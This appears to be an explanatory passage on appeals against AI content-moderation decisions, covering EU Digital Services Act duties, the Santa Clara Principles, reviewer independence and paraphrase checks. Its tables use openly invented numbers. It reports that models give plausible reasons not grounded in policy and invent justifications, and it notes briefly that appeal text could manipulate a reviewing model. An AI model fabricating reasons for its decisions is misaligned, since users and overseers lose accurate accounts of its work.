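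Job seekers therefore seem to value an appeal partly for its own sake. Another explanation is that they expected appeals to work less well at an employer whose system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues told them that a human would review a rejection, but not how often the review would change it.

The risk of satisfying people without helping them is greater with language models, because a chatbot can easily reply politely and give fluent reasons even if it can't reverse the decision. This may be harmless when the removal was correct, and a clear explanation may help the user follow the rule next time, but when the removal was wrong, the chatbot's reply could persuade someone to drop a good case.

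To tell satisfaction from correction, a study has to establish which removals were wrong and measure people's reactions separately. A platform could do this in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of appealed removals, and have experts judge each one against the policy without seeing the result of the appeal.
2. Assign each appeal at random to one of several procedures, for example with or without a box for the user's explanation, and with a review by the original model or by an independent reviewer.
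3. Ask users how fair the procedure was, once before they learn the result and again afterwards.
4. For each procedure, compare the fairness ratings with the shares of wrongful and correct removals that it reversed.

The next table shows what such a study might find, using invented numbers. Each procedure handles 1,000 appeals, of which 300 concern wrongful removals.

| Procedure | Wrongful removals reversed (of 300) | Correct removals reversed (of 700) | Fairness rating before the result (1 to 5) |
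|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no explanation box | 30 | 70 | 2.1 |
| Original model, explanation box | 30 | 70 | 3.2 |
| Independent reviewer, explanation box | 240 | 35 | 3.2 |

Users rate the original model's review as fairer when the box is added, but the model still reverses correct and mistaken removals at the same rate, one in ten. The independent reviewer corrects most of the mistakes, yet users give it the same fairness rating as the original model with the box. The difference in accuracy shows up only in the experts' judgments.

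It is important to ask people about the procedure before they learn the result because Pan and colleagues found that their opinion of it depends heavily on whether they like the decision. Comparing only the people who lost their appeals wouldn't remove this problem. In the example, 30% of the people whose appeals the original model rejected had followed the rules, compared with 8% of those whose appeals the independent reviewer rejected, so the first group has more reason to feel wronged.

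The study wouldn't need to be large. It would need about 200 wrongful removals per procedure to detect an increase from 10% to 20% in the share reversed. If 30% of appeals concerned wrongful removals, that would mean roughly 670 appeals per procedure. Some users would get a procedure that the platform suspects is worse, so the platform should restore every post that the experts cleared as soon as those users have given their second rating.

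## What an appeals process needs

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or closes an account to give the user reasons, hear a complaint free of charge and cooperate with an outside review. These duties apply whether a person, a classifier or a language model made the decision.

### What EU law requires

Article 17, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires the platform's first message to the user to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the day the restriction begins. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off income from it and suspending the account. The platform must name the rule, explain why the post breaks it, set out the facts it relied on and say how to contest the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means, but it doesn't have to identify the model or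 the version of the policy given to the model.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". The platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Article 17 puts no such limit on the original decision, so a platform can let a model remove posts on its own as long as it discloses this.

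It is less clear how much the human has to do. Reading both the post and the complaint is clearly enough. Approving a hundred model-written rejections with one click might keep the decisions from being "solely" automated, but Article 20 also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, and nobody can diligently reject a complaint without reading it.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The article doesn't require them to complain to the platform first, and they can go to court at any stage. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Its decision doesn't bind either side. Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

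Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to RTÉ, their appeals didn't appear to let people give explanations or supporting evidence. Meta had let people choose a reason such as "to raise awareness" when they appealed hate-speech removals, so the Commission presumably wanted users to be able to say more. Meta's promises to fix this by the end of March 2027 are legally binding, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The proceedings began in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times, so users will have waited almost three years for the fix.

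Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that people appealing Meta's decisions will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files, for instance to prove that a Facebook page is theirs. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to disclose who will check this evidence and what part automation will play. The European Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

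### What the Santa Clara Principles add

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard for content moderation and are not designed as a template for regulation. Human-rights organisations and academics wrote the first version in 2018 and a more detailed second version in 2020 and 2021. Twelve major companies, including Facebook, had endorsed the Principles by then.

| Part of an appeal | Digital Services Act | Santa Clara Principles |
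|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The rule, the facts and an explanation | The specific clause, and enough detail to identify the post |
| Automation | Any use of automated means in the decision | How the platform detected and removed the post |
| Who decides | Qualified staff supervise; not solely automated | A person or panel with no part in the first decision |
| New information | Platforms must make it possible to substantiate a complaint | The reviewer must consider what the user adds |
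| Time | "Without undue delay"; outside bodies have 90 to 180 days | A stated timeline, progress tracking and faster appeals in urgent cases |
| Language | Article 20 sets no language for complaints | The user's language, and a reviewer who knows it and the culture |

The most important difference is that the Act would let the employee who removed a post also decide the complaint, while the Principles require someone new to the case. But the Principles date from before language models made many of these decisions. If a model removed the post, any human reviewer meets this requirement, even one who reads only the model's explanation and agrees with it without forming an independent judgment.

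### Enough evidence to look again, and enough to reverse

Philosophers have also asked what people need to know to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps people get a better result next time. Suppose Facebook tells the woman who quoted a slur that her post would have stayed up without it. This is recourse, because she learns how to avoid another removal but gets no reason to think that this one was a mistake. Knowing that the model would have removed the post whether or not she condemned the slur would help her more in challenging the removal, because it suggests the model ignored the exception.

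Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability in terms of the triggering standard.

An appeals process should require less to start a review than to overturn a decision. If users must prove a mistake before anyone looks at their case, many with good cases will fail, because the platform holds most of the evidence. If raising a doubt is enough to win, people who posted real abuse will get their posts back too. Under the Digital Services Act, any affected user can start a review by complaining, but the platform has to reverse its decision only if there are sufficient grounds. A platform that rejects complaints within moments, without examining them, in effect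 requires users to prove a mistake before it will review their case.

An explanation can be true and still be useless for an appeal. The same decision usually has many true explanations of the form "if this had been different, the result would have changed", and a platform can choose the one least likely to prompt a challenge. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work. Listing every explanation isn't practical, since five features that might matter can change in 31 combinations. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. On a social media platform, however, a harasser could use the same questions to find out how to disguise an insult.

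Some errors have a simpler remedy, which is to show people the information used to decide their case. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. A what-if explanation might not reveal the error, but the applicant would notice it if the bank showed her the record. A platform could show users what its model received, including text extracted from images and any translation. The Brazilian user who posted about breast cancer would have seen that Meta's system had missed the words "Breast Cancer" in the picture.

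### The notice and the user's reply

An appeal starts with the notice, which should identify the post and the rule because people can't answer an accusation they don't know. If a model made the decision, the notice should include that too, because it helps the user guess what went wrong. For instance, the model may have misread text in an image or missed the irony in a caption. The platform should record which versions of the model and the policy it used. People who have lost their accounts must still be able to open the notice, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend.

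But the model may not have based its decision on the rule cited in the notice. Drawing on Facebook's hate-speech policy, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that platforms have come to write precise rules while their models enforce them more like standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, because it leaves the judgment to whoever enforces it. They say a model in effect applies a vast number of unwritten, context-dependent micro-rules, which they call "rules by the millions". If they are right, a notice that cites one written rule makes the decision look simpler than it was.

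Meta's researchers found that trained models often gave plausible reasons that weren't based on the policy. A user who receives such a reason may spend the whole appeal answering the wrong charge. To check a reason, the platform can delete the cited rule from the prompt and run the post again. If the model still removes the post, something other than that rule was probably enough to produce the decision. The reason could still be correct, because a post can break two rules, but the result justifies human review. If the reviewer then upholds the removal under a different rule, as Meta did with the Colombian police cartoon, the user needs a chance to answer the new charge.

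The user also needs a way to add context that the post doesn't show, such as what the author meant. An explanation that the reviewer can't verify may be reason enough to read the post more carefully, but not to restore it.

### A reviewer who doesn't repeat the mistake

The choice of reviewer can matter more than everything else in the process. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 5,000 posts and every user appeals. The number of mistakes that survive depends on how often the second review repeats the first one's error:

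mistakes left standing = wrongful removals appealed × share of mistakes repeated

| Who hears the appeals | Share of mistakes repeated | Wrongful removals left standing |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who judges independently and misses 10% | 10% | 500 |
| The same reviewer, but accepting the model's verdict unread in half of cases | 55% | 2,750 |
| The same model, repeating 80% of its errors | 80% | 4,000 |

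These rates are assumptions, but they show why a model's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it will handle appeals. A model that judges 98% of all posts correctly could still repeat 80% of its mistakes on appeal, because it has already misjudged all 5,000 of these cases.

Reviewers can be more or less independent of the model that made the first decision. A person who misjudges 10% of ordinary posts will probably misjudge more than 10% of the posts a model wrongly removed, since a post that misleads a model may mislead people too. A different model may share many of the first one's errors, and in ModerationBench different models often agreed. A platform can measure how many of these errors each review procedure misses by testing it on removals that experts have found to be wrong. The test should also include correct removals, because a reviewer who granted every appeal would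 correct every mistake but also restore every violation.

The middle row of the table shows what happens when human reviewers defer to the model. Agreeing with a confident verdict is quick, and a reviewer who disagrees may have to explain why. The platform can reduce the pressure to agree by hiding the model's verdict and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer can then read the model's reasons, which may point out something useful, such as a coded insult, and explain any change of mind. Mixing in removals already known to be wrong would show which reviewers approve everything. Huang and Grote exclude decisions shared between people and models from their analysis, partly because a person contesting one would also need to know how the human had used the model's recommendation. Keeping both judgments on file would make it possible to find out.

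Reviewers also need time to investigate. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer rechecks appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. In a sample of 27 cases, the second reviewer overturned 19. The overturned cases involved an average of 4.89 investigative actions, such as contacting a supplier or checking an invoice, compared with 2.00 in the other eight. According to Du and colleagues, second reviewers often reverse a decision more because they check things the first reviewer hadn't than because they reason better about the same file.

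The sample is very small, and the extra checks may not have caused the reversals, because a reviewer who is already inclined to reverse a decision may do more work to justify it. One of the paper's tables also attributes these counts to the system that analysed the cases, so they may not match exactly what people did. A social media post usually gives a reviewer less to investigate than a seller's invoices do, but a dispute over a closed account can require just as much investigation. A reviewer who only rereads the original file in such a dispute will probably miss some mistakes.

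### Deadlines, language and repairs

A correct decision can come too late to help. Meta restored the breast-cancer post only after the awareness campaign had ended. One seller in Du and colleagues' study needed three appeals over 107 days to overturn a penalty for expired food, the seller's only defect in more than 4,500 transactions. The Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for urgent material such as political posts during an election. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that timelines be public, and Dimitratou wants the Commission to press Meta for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

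A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the platform misses it. Meta's systems have closed reports and appeals that nobody reviewed in time, which leaves the original decision in place and rewards the platform for being slow. The platform should instead restore most posts until someone has reviewed them. Threats and sexual images of real people are exceptions, because they can do serious harm in even a few days online.

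The reviewer should be fluent in the language of the post, because a translation can lose the meaning in dispute. An outside body may not have a fluent reviewer either, because Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each body to work in at least one official EU language, but no more than that. Someone who posts in Arabic or Tamil may find no body that can read the original.

Restoring a post doesn't undo all the consequences of removing it. Meta cancels the strike when an appeal succeeds, but the mistaken strike may already have made later penalties worse. On Facebook, nine strikes bring a seven-day block and ten bring a 30-day block, so one mistaken strike can add 23 days. The platform should recalculate every penalty that depended on the cancelled strike. It should also correct the label in its training data and in any bank of images it uses to match new posts, or it may repeat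 the mistake.

One successful appeal can reveal many more mistakes. If one in ten people with wrongly removed posts appeals, each success stands for nine others who lost a post and didn't complain. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule. To do this, the reviewer has to record why the first decision was wrong:

- If the model lacked information, such as the text in an image, the platform should fix the input and recheck other posts with the same gap.
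- If the policy was ambiguous, its authors should rewrite it, then rerun posts removed under the old wording.
- If the policy was clear and the model misapplied it, the platform should test the model on similar posts and send them to people until it improves.

Without such a record, engineers may keep adjusting a prompt when the real problem is the rule. Du and colleagues found that first reviewers on the e-commerce platform were inconsistent largely because several overlapping sets of internal instructions were in force. A better model would have worked from the same conflicting instructions.

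### Whether a model may hear appeals

The best argument for letting a model hear appeals is that some would otherwise get no review, as when Meta's systems close complaints unread. A model could also ask for a missing document straight away, whereas a person might take weeks to get to the case.

Du and colleagues tested how closely a model could match the second reviewers in the e-commerce appeals. They used Claude Sonnet 4.0, and stronger models have since been released.

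| System | Cases matching the human reviewer |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.8% |
| Model that can also request more information | 87.5% |
| Full system, which adds structured records of past appeals | 95.8% |

The percentages fit 17, 21 and 23 matches out of 24, so six cases separate the best result from the worst. With so few cases, the full system's true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The scoring also favoured the second and third systems, because a request for information could count as a match and the model alone couldn't make such requests. The ability to request information is still valuable because, according to the paper, models without it tend to invent reasons, such as that a supplier's documents appear authentic when the model can't check them.

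The full system then ran alongside human reviewers on 136 live appeals. It matched them in 132, or 97.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3%, which would be 131. The reviewers also approved all 47 appeals that the system approved. The system rejected one seller whom the reviewers reinstated, and asked for more information in three cases that the reviewers rejected using internal tools. These results are encouraging, but they measure agreement with human decisions, so they don't show how often both were wrong.

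There are also good reasons against having a model review appeals. Here the model reviewed people's decisions, so it had no special tendency to repeat their errors. A model that reviews its own decisions, or those of a similar model, loses this advantage. A complaint also becomes part of the model's prompt, so a dishonest user can fill it with text designed to manipulate the model. Neumann and colleagues' objection that models can't take responsibility for their decisions applies even more to appeals than to first decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept a system's authority, and that they also need an impartial second look. Work on procedural justice suggests that an automated process can seem fair, but users may find it hard to see a model as impartial about its own decision.

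Letting a model grant appeals but not refuse them is a reasonable compromise. In the live test, this would have left people to decide 89 of the 136 appeals, including the one from the seller whom the system wrongly rejected. The model could still grant appeals it shouldn't. Even with 47 correct approvals out of 47, the true error rate could be about 6%, and restoring a post can hurt the person who reported it. Article 20 requires staff to supervise favourable decisions too. Staff could recheck a sample of the model's approvals, but it is unclear from the article whether that would be enough.

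### Using flips to prevent wrongful removals

A platform can catch some mistakes before anyone has to appeal. When a model's verdict on a post flips under a paraphrase of the policy, that verdict is unreliable, so the platform can look for flips before it imposes a sanction:

1. Write several versions of the policy, and have people check that they mean the same, including the scope of every exception.
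2. Run each new post under the usual version.
3. If the model flags the post, run it again under the other versions.
4. If all the verdicts agree, apply the sanction and send the notice.
5. If any verdict differs, send the post to a person and impose no sanction until that person has decided.

When the verdict flips between versions, that is enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision, because either verdict could be right. The platform therefore shouldn't clear the post automatically or decide by a majority vote among the versions.

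Suppose the model's verdict on 1,000 of the 5,000 wrongly flagged posts changes under a paraphrase. A person reviews those 1,000 posts before removal and misses 10% of the errors, so 900 users never lose their posts. Catching errors before removal matters because most people don't appeal.

In the other 4,000 mistakes, the model flags the post under every version. An appeal to the same model would probably correct few of these unless the user added something new, because checking the paraphrases has already identified the cases where its decision was likely to change. A platform that checks for flips before removing posts therefore has even more reason to send appeals to an independent reviewer.

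The method could send many posts to human reviewers. In the earlier example, 15 of the 40 flagged posts were not flagged under a second wording, so people would have to review those 15, and further wordings would add to the number. A platform that can't afford this for every post could start with account closures, where a mistake harms the user most. Delay is also dangerous when a post may contain a real threat. The platform can hide such a post while someone checks it, but in the EU even temporary hiding is a restriction that the platform must explain to the user.

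### Costs and bad-faith appeals

Human review of appeals is expensive, but large platforms can probably afford it. People in the EU contested 165 million decisions in about two years. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4.1 million hours a year. Platforms would need some 3,200 full-time reviewers in total if each spends 1,300 hours a year on cases. If one complaint in ten took half an hour, they would need about 6,000. Simpler forms will probably bring more complaints, so these figures may be too low.

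CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, points out in *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that platforms mostly pay the fees for outside review, whatever the outcome. Under Article 21 the fees can't exceed the review body's own costs, but they still give platforms a financial reason to correct mistakes before a case gets that far.

Free appeals attract some people who know they broke the rules. Spammers can use language models to write thousands of plausible complaints, which take up time that reviewers need for other users. In *Practical Considerations for Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement (ODS) under Article 21*, Hughes calls for appropriate standards on managing abuse. Under the Act, a user who has manifestly acted in bad faith in an outside dispute may already have to reimburse the platform's costs. Article 23 also requires platforms, after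 a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

The second safeguard could hurt the people that appeals are meant to protect. If a model consistently misreads an activist who often quotes slurs to condemn them, and also rejects her appeals, she would have a record of many complaints and no successes, much like a spammer. Article 23 requires the platform to assess each case individually, considering the number and share of unfounded complaints, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. A platform should therefore count a complaint against a user only if an independent human reviewer has found it manifestly unfounded.
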